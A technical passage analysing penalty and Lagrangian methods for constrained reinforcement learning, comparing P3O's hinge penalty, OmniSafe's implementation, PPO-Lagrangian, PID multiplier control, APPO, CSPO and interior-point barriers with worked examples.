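The second way is to normalize the advantages and keep $\kappa$ fixed. Zhang and colleagues rescale the advantage estimates to roughly follow a standard normal distribution in every task. They found that one fixed coefficient then gave good results across tasks. Their parameter list gives a single value for it, 20, and doesn't include the growth constant or the cap.

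Normalization makes the scale of the loss similar across tasks, but the threshold can still differ widely. It was 1 at the fork and 20 in the earlier example with widely varying cost advantages, so a coefficient of 20 is well above the threshold at the fork but leaves no margin in the earlier example. Zhang and colleagues got good results with 20, but they don't report the multipliers of their tasks, so we can't tell how close 20 was to the threshold.

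## What the code computes from sampled data

Experiments with P3O test a program, which may not compute the loss that Zhang and colleagues derived. They built their implementation on OpenAI's code for benchmarking safe reinforcement learning, and their paper links to that code but not to an implementation of P3O. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022) presents a driving toolkit from P3O's first author. It lists a method called Exact Penalty Optimization among mostly off-policy algorithms, which reuse old data in a way that PPO doesn't. The library that *OmniSafe* (2023) introduced for research on safe reinforcement learning has a public program named P3O.

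### OmniSafe's version of the loss

OmniSafe's P3O class extends the library's PPO class, which supplies the reward loss, and adds

$$\kappa\,\max\Big\{0,\;\operatorname{mean}\big[r(\theta)A_C\big]+\bar C-d\Big\},$$

where $\bar C$ is the average cost of recent episodes. The reference page, OmniSafe's *Penalty Function Algorithms*, also gives the cost term as the plain ratio times the cost advantage. The code differs from the paper in several ways:

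| | Zhang and colleagues | OmniSafe |
|---|---|---|
| Cost term | Clipped | Not clipped |
| Offset in the hinge | $(1-\gamma)(J_C-d)$ | $\bar C-d$ |
| Cost in the offset | Discounted total for the current policy | Undiscounted total, averaged over the last 50 finished episodes |
| Scaling of cost advantages | Roughly standard normal | Centered only |
| Coefficient | Rising schedule, or fixed at 20 | Fixed, read from a configuration file |
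| KL check | After every gradient step | After every pass through the data, if switched on |

Without clipping, the cost term keeps its full slope however far the policy has moved. With P3O's clipped loss and $\kappa=20$, the robot that starts with a fast-lane probability of 0.9 needs seven updates to get back to its limit. Fully minimizing the unclipped loss with any $\kappa$ above 4 lowers that probability to 0.5, which meets the limit, in one update.

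That is ideal at the fork, where the robot makes a single choice and the cost estimate is exact. But the detour's ratio in that update is 5, and in a longer task the old data would be of little use for evaluating a policy that different. While the hinge is active and $\kappa$ is large, the KL check and the number of passes through the data are the main limits on the step.

### An offset of 5 or 0.05

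Suppose a robot's episodes last 1,000 steps and have an average total cost of 30, and the cost limit is 25. OmniSafe's offset is then 5. If we treat 30 as the paper's $J_C$, the paper's offset at $\gamma=0.99$ is $0.01\times5=0.05$.

Even 0.05 is too large for this robot, because 30 is an undiscounted total. OmniSafe sums the raw costs of each episode, while the paper's $J_C$ discounts them. If the cost is spread evenly over the episode, the discounted total is about 3 and the matching limit is 2.5, so the paper's formula gives an offset of 0.005. This equals the excess cost per step, 5/1,000. That is the right scale because the average of ratio times advantage approximates the change in cost per step. OmniSafe's offset is 1,000 times as large. The two offsets would agree if an episode had only one step, as at the fork.

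Since the offset has no gradient, its size only determines when the hinge is active. With an offset of 0.05, the hinge switches off once the predicted change in cost falls below −0.05. If the cost advantages have a mean absolute value of 1, shifting every ratio by 5% in the direction that lowers cost is enough to reach this threshold. The rest of the update can then improve the reward, and the hinge switches back on if the predicted change rises above −0.05.

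With an offset of 5, the hinge can't switch off during the update, at least if the advantages are accurate. A state's cost value is the expected discounted cost from that state on under the old policy. A new policy can at best reduce this to zero, so the predicted change can't be lower than minus the average value. In episodes with a total cost of 30, each unit of cost adds at most $1/(1-\gamma)=100$ to the sum of the values of the steps up to it. The average value over 1,000 steps is therefore at most $30\times100/1000=3$, which isn't enough to cancel the offset of 5. By the same calculation, the hinge stays active for the whole update whenever the average episode cost is above about 27.8.

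Below the limit, the mismatch has the opposite effect: the penalty usually stays off even if the update takes the policy over the limit. At an average cost of 20, for example, OmniSafe's offset is −5, and PPO's small steps will rarely raise the predicted change by that much. The paper's smaller offset lets the hinge respond to a predicted violation before any new episodes are run, while OmniSafe's hinge generally responds only after completed episodes have raised the average above the limit.

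So OmniSafe mostly weights cost by either zero or the full $\kappa$ for a whole update. Theorem 1 describes an optimizer that can stop at the kink, where the predicted cost meets the limit, but OmniSafe's loss usually has no kink that the update can reach.

The large offset does have one practical advantage. It keeps the hinge active despite sampling noise, which matters because OmniSafe evaluates the hinge separately on each minibatch. If the cost advantages have a standard deviation of 2 and a minibatch has 100 independent samples, the minibatch average has a standard error of 0.2. With an offset of 0.05, the hinge would be active in only about 60% of minibatches at the start of the update, even though the policy is over its limit. With an offset of 5, it would be active in all of them.

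### The average over 50 episodes

The cost in OmniSafe's offset is also partly out of date, because the logger averages the costs of the last 50 finished episodes and doesn't clear them between batches. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* gives 20,000 steps per batch as the default for its benchmark runs. With 1,000-step episodes, a batch contains 20 episodes, so 40% of the average comes from the current policy, 40% from the one before and 20% from the one before that.

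If the cost has been 30 for several batches and then drops to 20, the average is $0.4\times20+0.6\times30=26$. The cost is now 5 below the limit of 25, but the penalty stays on for another update and pushes the cost lower. If the cost jumps from 20 to 30, the average is 24 and the penalty stays off. A longer average reduces the noise in the cost estimate but delays switching the penalty on and off.

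### The coefficient has different units

OmniSafe has separate switches for standardizing reward and cost advantages. The documentation describes the same treatment for both, but in the code the reward switch subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, while the cost switch only subtracts the mean.

OmniSafe divides only the reward advantages by $\sigma_R$, so the threshold is $\lambda^*/\sigma_R$ instead of the $\lambda^*\sigma_C/\sigma_R$ we get by also dividing the cost advantages by $\sigma_C$. For the earlier robot with $\lambda^*=2$, $\sigma_R=0.2$ and $\sigma_C=2$, the threshold is 10 instead of 20. If $\sigma_C$ were 0.2, the threshold would still be 10 in OmniSafe, but it would be 2 with both rescaled.

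OmniSafe can also change the threshold by subtracting a fixed multiple $w$ of each step's cost from the reward before it calculates the reward advantages. This setting is separate from $\kappa$. If the limit still binds, the hinge only has to supply the rest of the penalty, so the multiplier in the original units falls from $\lambda^*$ to $\lambda^*-w$. The P3O class doesn't set a default for $\kappa$ or change it during training, so to interpret a score we need the configuration as well as the algorithm's name.

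### What noise does to the kink

To compute the gradient of a hinge penalty, a program has to estimate both the cost, which determines whether the penalty is active, and the gradient of the cost. Wolf and colleagues point out that needing two separate estimates biases penalty methods in general stochastic optimization. We can see this bias for the hinge in a simple model.

Suppose the policy's true cost is $J_C$, and each update uses an estimate with a Gaussian error of standard deviation $s$. The errors are independent from one update to the next, and the steps are small. The penalty is on whenever the estimate exceeds the limit, so the average weight on cost is

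$$\bar w=\kappa\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{J_C-d}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. Without noise, this weight jumps from 0 to $\kappa$ at the limit. With noise, it rises smoothly and equals $\kappa/2$ when the true cost is exactly at the limit.

Near the limit, the reward favors more cost at a rate of $\lambda^*$ per unit, and the penalty opposes it with an average weight of $\bar w$. Training settles where the two are equal:

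$$J_C=d+s\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\lambda^*}{\kappa}\right).$$

Suppose $\lambda^*=2$, as in the two-action problem, the cost limit is 25, and the costs of single episodes have a standard deviation of 20. The average cost of 50 independent episodes then has a standard deviation of $s=20/\sqrt{50}\approx2.8$. Here $\kappa$ is in the original units of reward and cost, so in OmniSafe it corresponds to the configured value times $\sigma_R$.

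| $\kappa$ | Share of updates with the penalty on | Where the cost settles | Cost for $d=25$, $s=2.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 95% | 1.67 $s$ above the limit | 29.7 |
| 2.5 | 80% | 0.84 $s$ above | 27.4 |
| 4 | 50% | at the limit | 25 |
| 20 | 10% | 1.28 $s$ below | 21.4 |
| 100 | 2% | 2.05 $s$ below | 19.2 |

If the exactness theorem applied, the cost would be 25 in every row, since all these coefficients exceed the multiplier $\lambda^*$. In the model, a coefficient between $\lambda^*$ and $2\lambda^*$ leaves the constraint violated, and a coefficient above $2\lambda^*$ makes the policy too cautious. At $\kappa=20$, the robot loses about 7 units of reward because it leaves 3.6 units of the allowed cost unused, each worth 2 units of reward.

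The noisy hinge penalty is not exact because averaging over the errors smooths out its kink. The average penalty is already positive when the true cost equals the limit, so lowering the cost further still reduces the penalty. A quadratic penalty leaves a violation at any finite coefficient, whereas the noisy hinge can leave the cost above or below the limit, and its bias shrinks as the cost estimates improve. Four times as many episodes would halve $s$ and raise the cost at $\kappa=20$ to about 23.2.

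#### When the model fails

The model assumes that the size of each update step is proportional to the size of its gradient. At $\kappa=20$, the penalty pushes the cost down with a net strength of 18 when it is on, and the reward pushes the cost up with a strength of 2 when the penalty is off. One downward step therefore balances nine upward steps.

OmniSafe can cap the length of the gradient, which weakens this asymmetry. If the cap is low enough to apply to every step, the upward and downward steps are equally long, and they balance when the penalty is on half the time. In the model, this puts the cost at the limit for any $\kappa$ above $\lambda^*$. Adam, the optimizer that Zhang and colleagues cite, may have a similar but weaker effect because it divides each step by a running measure of recent gradient sizes. The excess caution in the table is predicted for plain gradient steps, so real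 programs may show less of it.

Even without noise, large steps can also make the policy too cautious, because it oscillates around the kink described earlier. If the cost rises by 0.5 per update while the penalty is off and falls by 4.5 when it is on, its average over the cycle is about 2 below the limit. A smaller learning rate would correct this, but more episodes per estimate wouldn't.

### What a P3O score can test

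A benchmark score for OmniSafe's P3O measures how well the implementation controls cost on a given set of tasks at one penalty coefficient. A good score is evidence that switching a fixed penalty on and off works in practice. It isn't evidence for Theorem 1, which is about the exact minimum of a loss with a different offset and no sampling error. The theorem's distinctive claim is that the solution stays the same for every coefficient above the multiplier, and results from a single coefficient can't test that.

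A poor score doesn't refute the theorem either. If a policy stays above its limit, the penalty coefficient may be below the threshold, perhaps because a small $\sigma_R$ has raised the threshold. If the policy stays too far below its limit, the cause may be noise, long steps or old episodes.

A more informative experiment would first estimate the multiplier by training with two slightly different limits and comparing the rewards. It would then train with several coefficients above that estimate, keeping the scaling of the advantages fixed. If the hinge is exact in practice, the final cost should be the same for every coefficient. If the noise model is right, the cost should fall slowly as $\kappa$ rises, by about 2 standard errors between $2\lambda^*$ and $50\lambda^*$, and averaging four times as many episodes should halve that fall.

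## Adaptive multipliers compared with a fixed coefficient

PPO-Lagrangian adjusts its weight on cost until the measured cost settles at the limit, so the user doesn't have to guess the multiplier $\lambda^*$. Instead, the user has to choose the weight's initial value and how fast it changes.

### One iteration of PPO-Lagrangian

Each iteration has three steps:

1. Run the current policy and measure its average cost $J_C$.
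2. Change the multiplier from $\lambda$ to $\max(0,\lambda+\alpha(J_C-d))$, where $\alpha$ is the dual step.
3. Train the policy with PPO on reward minus $\lambda$ times cost.

OmniSafe follows this order and gives PPO a single combined advantage:

$$A=\frac{A_R-\lambda A_C}{1+\lambda}.$$

For the robot at the fork that takes the fast lane with probability 0.4, the combined advantage of the fast lane is 18 at $\lambda=1$, zero at $\lambda=4$ and −6 at $\lambda=9$. PPO therefore makes the fast lane more likely at $\lambda=1$ and less likely at $\lambda=9$. PPO's clipping applies once here, to the combined advantage, whereas P3O clips reward and cost separately. The PPO-Lagrangian implementation in the FSRL library clips the reward term but not the cost term.

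Dividing by $1+\lambda$ makes the weights on reward and cost add up to 1 without changing which policy is best for a given $\lambda$. A large multiplier therefore can't produce a huge step. Without the division, the fast lane's advantage at $\lambda=9$ would be −60. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) introduces the division for this reason and also uses it in its baselines. OmniSafe's *The Lagrange Algorithms* describes the same factor in the library's version for TRPO, a predecessor of PPO. Adam already adjusts steps to recent gradient sizes, so the division probably matters most when $\lambda$ is changing quickly.

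OmniSafe measures the excess in undiscounted cost per episode for both PPO-Lagrangian and P3O. The mismatch in units does less harm in PPO-Lagrangian, because it uses the excess only to update $\lambda$ instead of adding it to the advantages. The multiplier keeps changing until the measured cost reaches the limit, whatever the units of the advantages.

### The hinge as a capped multiplier

Let $g=J_C-d$ be the excess cost. A short identity connects the two methods:

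$$\kappa\max(0,g)=\max_{0\le\lambda\le\kappa}\lambda g .$$

The right-hand side is linear in $\lambda$, so it is largest at $\lambda=\kappa$ if $g$ is positive and at $\lambda=0$ if $g$ is negative. When $g=0$, every $\lambda$ gives zero. A hinge penalty is therefore a Lagrangian whose multiplier can't exceed $\kappa$ and adjusts immediately to the policy's cost, whereas PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier adjusts slowly and usually has no cap.

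The exactness condition $\kappa>\lambda^*$ means that the cap on the multiplier must be higher than the multiplier required to enforce the constraint. Suppose we cap PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier at 1.9 in the two-action problem, where the reward is $1+2p$, the cost is $p$, the limit is 0.25 and $\lambda^*=2$. The multiplier rises to the cap and stays there, and the best policy always chooses the costly action B, as it does under a hinge with $\kappa=1.9$.

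The difference in timing matters even when the cap is high enough. PPO-Lagrangian keeps the cost weight $\lambda$ fixed while it updates the policy, so the best policy in this problem has $p=0$ or $p=1$ (unless $\lambda$ is exactly 2). The hinge's weight changes from 0 to $\kappa$ as $p$ passes 0.25, so $p=0.25$ is its only solution for any $\kappa$ above 2.

### Why the multiplier cycles

Suppose that PPO-Lagrangian finds the best policy for the current $\lambda$ in every round, that the dual step is 0.8 and that $\lambda$ starts at 0.1. A round of B exceeds the limit by 0.75 and raises $\lambda$ by 0.6. A round of the free action A is 0.25 below the limit and lowers $\lambda$ by 0.2. The policy chooses B while $\lambda$ rises from 0.1 through 0.7, 1.3 and 1.9 to 2.5. It then chooses A while $\lambda$ falls through 2.3 and 2.1 to 1.9, and the cycle 1.9, 2.5, 2.3, 2.1 repeats indefinitely.

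The policy chooses B in one round out of four. Over a cycle, the average cost is 0.25 and the average reward is 1.5, the same as at the constrained optimum. But the policy is not optimal in any single round, and in every fourth round its cost is four times the limit.

The good average isn't a coincidence. Each update raises $\lambda$ by at least $\alpha g$, so after $N$ rounds

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} g_k\;\le\;\frac{\lambda_N-\lambda_0}{\alpha N}.$$

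As long as $\lambda$ stays bounded, the average excess can't stay above zero in the long run. That is enough if we keep all the policies and pick one at random for each run, but not if we deploy the last policy, which may be the one that always chooses B.

With a smaller dual step of 0.08, the policy still jumps between A and B, even though $\lambda$ stays within about 0.06 of the optimum once it gets there. The smaller step also lengthens the opening stretch of violations from four rounds to 32. If $\lambda$ instead starts too high, at 10 with the original step of 0.8, the policy chooses A for 40 rounds and earns 1 instead of 1.5. $\lambda$ falls slowly because the policy can be at most 0.25 below the limit, although it can be 0.75 above.

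#### When the policy moves gradually

PPO doesn't jump to the best policy in one update. In a gradual version, each iteration first updates $\lambda$ with a dual step of 0.4 and then changes $p$ by $0.1(2-\lambda)$. If $p$ starts at 0.25 and $\lambda$ at 1.6, $p$ swings between about 0.05 and 0.45. Each full swing takes about 31 iterations, and the swings never die out.

The oscillations persist because $\lambda$ keeps rising for as long as the cost is above the limit. It therefore peaks when the cost has just returned to the limit, a quarter of a cycle after the cost itself peaked, and this pushes the cost below the limit. Stooke and colleagues show this lag in training curves for a simulated robot. In control theory, a rule that adds up past errors is called integral control, and this kind of lag is typical when it is badly tuned.

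They also describe the motion with an equation from Platt and Barr's work of 1988. For minimizing a loss $f(x)$ subject to $g(x)=0$, small steps on $x$ and $\lambda$ give

$$\ddot x+A\dot x+\alpha\,g\,\nabla g=0,\qquad A=\nabla^2 f+\lambda\nabla^2 g .$$

This is the equation of an oscillator, with $A$ as the damping. In the two-action problem, reward and cost are linear in $p$, so $A$ is zero and the oscillation doesn't die out. A neural network adds curvature, which can damp the oscillation or make it worse.

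In the gradual example, quadrupling the dual step to 1.6 halves both the size of the swings and the time they take. Stooke and colleagues saw a similar pattern with a four-legged robot. As they raised the dual step, the oscillations in cost became smaller and faster and eventually disappeared. At the highest values, however, the multiplier fluctuated so much that the robot earned less reward. Convergence proofs also rely on a multiplier that moves more slowly than the policy, which favors a smaller dual step.

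The hinge penalty also oscillates with policy steps this large. With $\kappa=4$ and the same starting point, $p$ alternates between 0.25 and 0.45. Making the steps ten times smaller reduces this jump from 0.2 to 0.02, but it reduces PPO-Lagrangian's swings only from about 0.2 on each side of the limit to 0.06.

### PID control of the multiplier

Stooke and colleagues replace the plain update with a PID rule, which combines proportional, integral and derivative control:

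$$\lambda_k=\max\big(0,\;K_P\,g_k+K_I\,I_k+K_D\max(0,\,J_{C,k}-J_{C,k-1})\big),$$

where $I_k$ is a running sum of the excess, kept at zero or above. The proportional term responds to the current excess. The derivative term responds when the cost is rising, even if it is still below the limit, and ignores falling costs. With $K_P=K_D=0$, the rule is PPO-Lagrangian's update with a dual step of $K_I$.

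In the gradual example, adding a proportional term with $K_P=1$ shrinks the swings to about a fifth of their size in each cycle. The resting point doesn't move, because the proportional and derivative terms vanish when the cost is steady at the limit. The term that Montenegro and colleagues use to discourage large multipliers also damps the oscillation, but it moves the resting point.

The integral term is needed because proportional control alone leaves some constraint violation, which is also why a quadratic penalty is inexact. The penalty $\frac{K_P}{2}\max(0,g)^2$ acts as proportional control by putting a weight of $K_P\max(0,g)$ on cost, and that weight equals $\lambda^*$ only if some violation remains. The hinge penalty acts as an on-off controller, like a thermostat. It needs no remaining violation, but it switches abruptly.

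Stooke and colleagues tested proportional gains of 0.25 and 1 on four Safety Gym tasks, with four runs per setting. Both gains reduced the total violation during training for a wide range of the integral gain $K_I$, but when $K_I$ exceeded about 0.1, the integral term dominated and the advantage disappeared. In a separate test, derivative control prevented the cost from overshooting. Independent support is weaker, as *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID control and a plain multiplier on its own tasks, even after considerable tuning.

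PID control is still sensitive to units. If all rewards become ten times larger, the multiplier's starting value and all three gains must grow by the same factor. Stooke and colleagues therefore multiply the cost gradient by the length of the reward gradient divided by the length of the cost gradient. With this correction, training was nearly identical when they made rewards ten times larger or smaller.

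The correction could also help a fixed coefficient. At a constrained optimum, the reward gradient is $\lambda^*$ times the cost gradient, so the ratio of their lengths is $\lambda^*$ and the rescaled multiplier is 1. A hinge would then have a local threshold of 1 in every task, although gradient noise would distort the ratio. P3O standardizes the advantages instead, which doesn't make the threshold the same across tasks.

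### Quadratic terms inside the update

PID control changes $\lambda$ between updates, but the weight on cost stays constant during each update, so with exact best responses the policy would still jump between A and B. Two other methods add a quadratic term to the loss, so the weight also changes with the policy's cost during an update.

#### APPO

Dai and colleagues (2023) apply the augmented Lagrangian, a method from the 1960s, to PPO. As Belouadah and colleagues describe it, their algorithm, APPO, replaces $\lambda g$ in the loss with

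$$\frac{1}{2\sigma}\Big(\max(0,\lambda+\sigma g)^2-\lambda^2\Big).$$

The weight on cost is then $\max(0,\lambda+\sigma g)$, which rises with the excess and becomes the new $\lambda$ after the update. In the two-action problem, unless $p$ reaches 0 or 1 first, the policy stops where this weight equals 2, so the next multiplier is exactly $\lambda^*$.

Belouadah and colleagues report that, in APPO's theory, a large enough finite $\sigma$ makes the augmented problem exact. Exactness also requires the right multiplier. With $\sigma=4$ and $\lambda=0.1$, for example, the best policy has $p=0.725$, far over the limit. The augmented Lagrangian doesn't need an infinite coefficient because $\lambda$ enforces the constraint, whereas a pure quadratic penalty relies on $\sigma$ alone.

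They also say that the penalty activates early, because it starts at $g=-\lambda/\sigma$, below the limit. This is earlier than a hinge, but PPO-Lagrangian applies a weight of $\lambda$ to every unit of cost from zero up, and APPO's weight is smaller than $\lambda$ below the limit. If $\lambda$ overshoots to 2.1 in the example and $\sigma=0.8$, APPO reduces $p$ only to 0.125, whereas PPO-Lagrangian would reduce it to zero.

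#### CSPO

Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization (CSPO), by Belouadah and colleagues, adds a correction only above the limit and adjusts its strength to the slope of the constraint. The reasoning is geometric. If the gradient of $g$ with respect to the network's parameters has length $\|\nabla g\|$, the shortest step back to the limit has length $g/\|\nabla g\|$, to first order. A steep constraint needs a short step and a flat one needs a long step. To remove only a fraction $\alpha$ of the excess, the step is $\alpha$ times as long. (This $\alpha$ is not the dual step.)

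CSPO puts that step into the loss as a quadratic penalty:

$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\,w\,\max(0,g)^2,\qquad w=\frac{1}{\|\nabla g\|^2+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The program computes $w$ once at the start of each policy update. Together with the usual $\lambda g$, the effective multiplier is

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}}=\lambda+\alpha\,w\,\max(0,g).$$

The quadratic part acts at once when the policy exceeds the limit, while $\lambda$ follows with the plain update. With $\alpha=0$, CSPO becomes PPO-Lagrangian.

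In the two-action problem, the slope of the cost is 1, so $w$ is about 1. The table compares the methods with a starting multiplier of 0.1, a dual step of 0.8 and exact best responses. For APPO, $\sigma$ is also the dual step.

| Probability of B in round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| APPO, $\sigma=0.8$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
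| CSPO, $\alpha=0.85$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| CSPO, $\alpha=0.3$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Hinge, $\kappa=4$ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Here CSPO settles only if the dual step is no larger than $\alpha$. A larger step raises $\lambda$ above 2, and the policy then drops to $p=0$ because CSPO has no quadratic term below the limit. The CSPO paper sets $\alpha$ to 0.3 for navigation and 0.85 for locomotion.

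Belouadah and colleagues criticize augmented Lagrangians for using $\sigma$ as both the strength of the correction and the dual step size, which they say can make the multiplier grow too aggressively in deep reinforcement learning. In this small problem, however, APPO reaches the right multiplier because it uses the same $\sigma$ for both. Belouadah and colleagues list a $\sigma$ of 0.2 for APPO and a separate learning rate of 0.035 for the multiplier, so the version in their experiments apparently didn't use the same value for both.

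The program also takes a different step from the one that motivates CSPO. The gradient of the penalty equals the step back toward the limit, but Adam rescales that gradient and applies a learning rate of 0.0003. The pseudocode for $w$ also omits a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ that the loss includes. Implemented as written, this makes $w$ 10,000 times too large at $\gamma=0.99$, unless the program's upper bound on $w$ limits it. $w$ still depends on how steep the constraint is, but $\alpha$ isn't literally the fraction of the violation that an update removes.

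#### What the KKT result proves

Belouadah and colleagues prove that CSPO's problem has the same KKT solutions as the original one. CSPO keeps the constraint $g\le0$ and adds a quadratic penalty to the objective. Wherever the constraint holds, the penalty and its gradient are zero, so the KKT conditions don't change.

The same argument works for any $\alpha$, any $w$ and any other smooth penalty that is zero within the limit, so it gives no reason to prefer CSPO's penalty. It is also a much weaker claim than exactness. Exactness, as in P3O's Theorem 1, means that we can remove the constraint and still get the same solutions. If we removed the constraint from CSPO's problem and set $\lambda$ to zero, the quadratic penalty would leave a violation, so CSPO still relies on the multiplier to enforce the limit.

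The convergence analysis also covers the multiplier, but it restricts $\lambda$ to between 0 and $\lambda_{\max}$, while the published algorithm has no upper bound. To apply the theory, we would need a $\lambda_{\max}$ of at least $\lambda^*$, and choosing it involves nearly the same guess as choosing $\kappa$. With $\lambda_{\max}=1.9$ and $\alpha=0.85$, CSPO would stay about 0.12 over the limit in the two-action problem.

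### Do adaptive methods avoid tuning?

An adaptive multiplier still needs tuning, even though it doesn't require knowing $\lambda^*$ in advance. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* warns that these algorithms are sensitive to their settings. A high initial multiplier or multiplier learning rate can reduce reward, and low values can leave the policy over its constraint limit.

The default multiplier usually starts low. SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, from another library for safe reinforcement learning, sets the initial multiplier to 0.001 and the learning rate to 0.035, and updates the multiplier once per epoch with Adam. Under a steady violation, Adam's steps are about as large as the learning rate, whether the cost exceeds its limit by 1 or 100, so reaching a multiplier of 2 would take about 57 epochs.

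Belouadah and colleagues varied the multiplier's starting value and learning rate for PPO-Lagrangian and CSPO. PPO-Lagrangian was clearly more sensitive. High starting values often made its policy too conservative, and low ones could lead to long violations or oscillations. CSPO gave similar final results for starting values from 0.001 to 0.05, but at 0.1 its policy stayed too conservative and earned less reward. At a learning rate of 0.035, starting values of 0.001 and 0.1 are only about three updates apart, so slightly more conservative behavior early in training may be hard to reverse.

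CSPO also has its own $\alpha$ to set, and Belouadah and colleagues say the best value depends on the task. They tried making $\alpha$ grow with the violation, which controlled costs about as well as a well-tuned fixed value but didn't consistently improve the reward.

*Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025) reports the broadest test of update rules. It compares the plain rule with PID control on eight tasks, at two cost limits each and with ten seeds, and finds that neither is consistently better. On the four navigation tasks with a cost limit of 10, the plain rule's average cost met the limit on all four, and PID control's met it on one. With a limit of 25, PID control met it on three tasks and the plain rule on one.

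The test may understate what PID control can do. The proportional and integral gains were both 0.0001 and the derivative gain was zero, whereas Stooke and colleagues had used proportional gains of 0.25 and 1. On one task with a limit of 10, PID control ended at a cost of about 27. When the cost is about 17 over the limit, gains of 0.0001 raise the multiplier by only about 0.002 per update. But the same gains worked at one limit and failed at another, which is also an argument against the claim that adaptive methods need no tuning.

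### Does P3O have only one parameter?

With a fixed coefficient, P3O adds one number to PPO. The other methods add more:

| Method | Weight on cost | Settings added to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| P3O, fixed $\kappa$ | 0 or $\kappa$ | $\kappa$ |
| PPO-Lagrangian | $\lambda$ | starting $\lambda$, dual step |
| PID control | $\lambda$ | three gains, smoothing of the cost signal |
| APPO | $\max(0,\lambda+\sigma g)$ | starting $\lambda$, $\sigma$ |
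| CSPO | $\lambda+\alpha w\max(0,g)$ | starting $\lambda$, dual step, $\alpha$, bounds and smoothing for $w$ |

P3O has a single setting only if we treat everything else as given. The rising schedule for $\kappa$ has three, and the effect of a fixed $\kappa$ depends on how the implementation scales the advantages and estimates the excess cost. PPO-Lagrangian also depends on these choices, but its multiplier, unlike a fixed $\kappa$, can compensate for a change of scale.

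Belouadah and colleagues point out that a large $\kappa$ also amplifies errors in the cost gradient. With $\kappa=20$, $\lambda^*=2$ and plain gradient steps, the noisy hinge is active in about 10% of updates, so on average it weights cost as much as a constant multiplier of 2. But the hinge multiplies the errors by 20 whenever it is active, so their mean square is multiplied by $0.1\times20^2=40$, compared with $2^2=4$ for the constant multiplier. In general, the mean squared error with the hinge is $\kappa/\lambda^*$ times that with a constant multiplier of $\lambda^*$.

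An advantage of P3O is that any $\kappa$ above the threshold is exact in theory, so one large value can cover many tasks. An adaptive method has to find a single best multiplier, and its dual step can be too small or too large. To map the trade-off between reward and cost, Spoor and colleagues trained policies with 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10, then picked the best one for each cost limit. The best weight varied widely between tasks, but P3O's usual coefficient of 20 is above all the weights they tested. If the advantages are on a similar scale, 20 probably exceeds the threshold in most of the eight tasks.

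In a task that needs a multiplier of 30, P3O with $\kappa=20$ would stay over the limit however long it trained. PPO-Lagrangian would keep raising its multiplier, but at SafePO's learning rate it would take more than 850 epochs to reach 30, and Belouadah and colleagues trained for 500.

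## Other penalty shapes and moving thresholds

P3O's penalty is a hinge that starts at the limit. Other methods use a different curve, or keep the hinge and move the point where it starts.

In a convex problem with a binding limit, the policy settles where the penalty's slope, which is its weight on cost, equals the multiplier $\lambda^*$. A smooth penalty has no kink, so the policy settles at the limit only if the slope there is exactly $\lambda^*$. The two-action problem, with reward $1+2p$, cost $p$, limit 0.25 and $\lambda^*=2$, shows how far from the limit the policy settles.

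### Barriers inside the limit

Interior-point Policy Optimization, the method that Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*, proposed before P3O, adds a logarithmic barrier to PPO's clipped objective:

$$\max_\theta\;L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta)+\frac{1}{t}\sum_i\log\big(d_i-J_{C_i}(\pi_\theta)\big).$$

The logarithm falls to minus infinity as the cost approaches the limit. When the cost is below the limit by a margin $m$, its weight is $1/(tm)$, so the policy settles at a margin of $1/(t\lambda^*)$. In the two-action problem, $t=20$ gives $p=0.225$ and a reward of 1.45, and $t=50$ gives $p=0.24$ and a reward of 1.48. The best permitted reward is 1.5, so the loss is $1/t$ in both cases, and no finite $t$ removes it.

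Liu and colleagues prove that with several constraints the loss is at most the number of constraints divided by $t$. Their proof has the same gap as the proof of P3O's Theorem 1, so it covers convex problems but not neural networks in general.

Interior-Point Policy Optimization uses a logarithmic barrier to avoid CPO's second-order derivatives and the sensitivity of Lagrangian methods to the multiplier's starting value and learning rate. Unlike $\kappa$, the barrier's parameter $t$ doesn't need retuning when the units of cost change, because multiplying every cost and its limit by 1,000 only adds a constant to the logarithm. However, $t$ still depends on the units of reward.

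A very large $t$ would make the bias negligible, but Liu and colleagues found that it slowed convergence, and they suggest a binary search for a good value. A larger $t$ increases the curvature where the policy settles, which is $t\lambda^{*2}$. In the two-action problem, this is 80 at $t=20$ and 200 at $t=50$. Doubling $t$ halves the bias but doubles the curvature, which halves the largest stable step of plain gradient descent. Belouadah and colleagues describe the difficulty as steeper gradients near the boundary, but at any fixed margin a larger $t$ makes the barrier's slope smaller.

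The barrier is undefined for a policy whose cost is at or above the limit, because the logarithm needs a positive margin. Above the limit, the slope formula would give the wrong sign, and the update would raise the cost. IPO therefore needs a starting policy below the limit, or a separate procedure to find one.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, avoid this by replacing the last part of the barrier with a straight line. With $g$ for the cost minus the limit, their penalty is

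$$\varphi_\tau(g)=\begin{cases}-\frac{1}{\tau}\log(-g) & \text{if } g\le-\frac{1}{\tau^2},\\[2pt] \tau g-\frac{1}{\tau}\log\frac{1}{\tau^2}+\frac{1}{\tau} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

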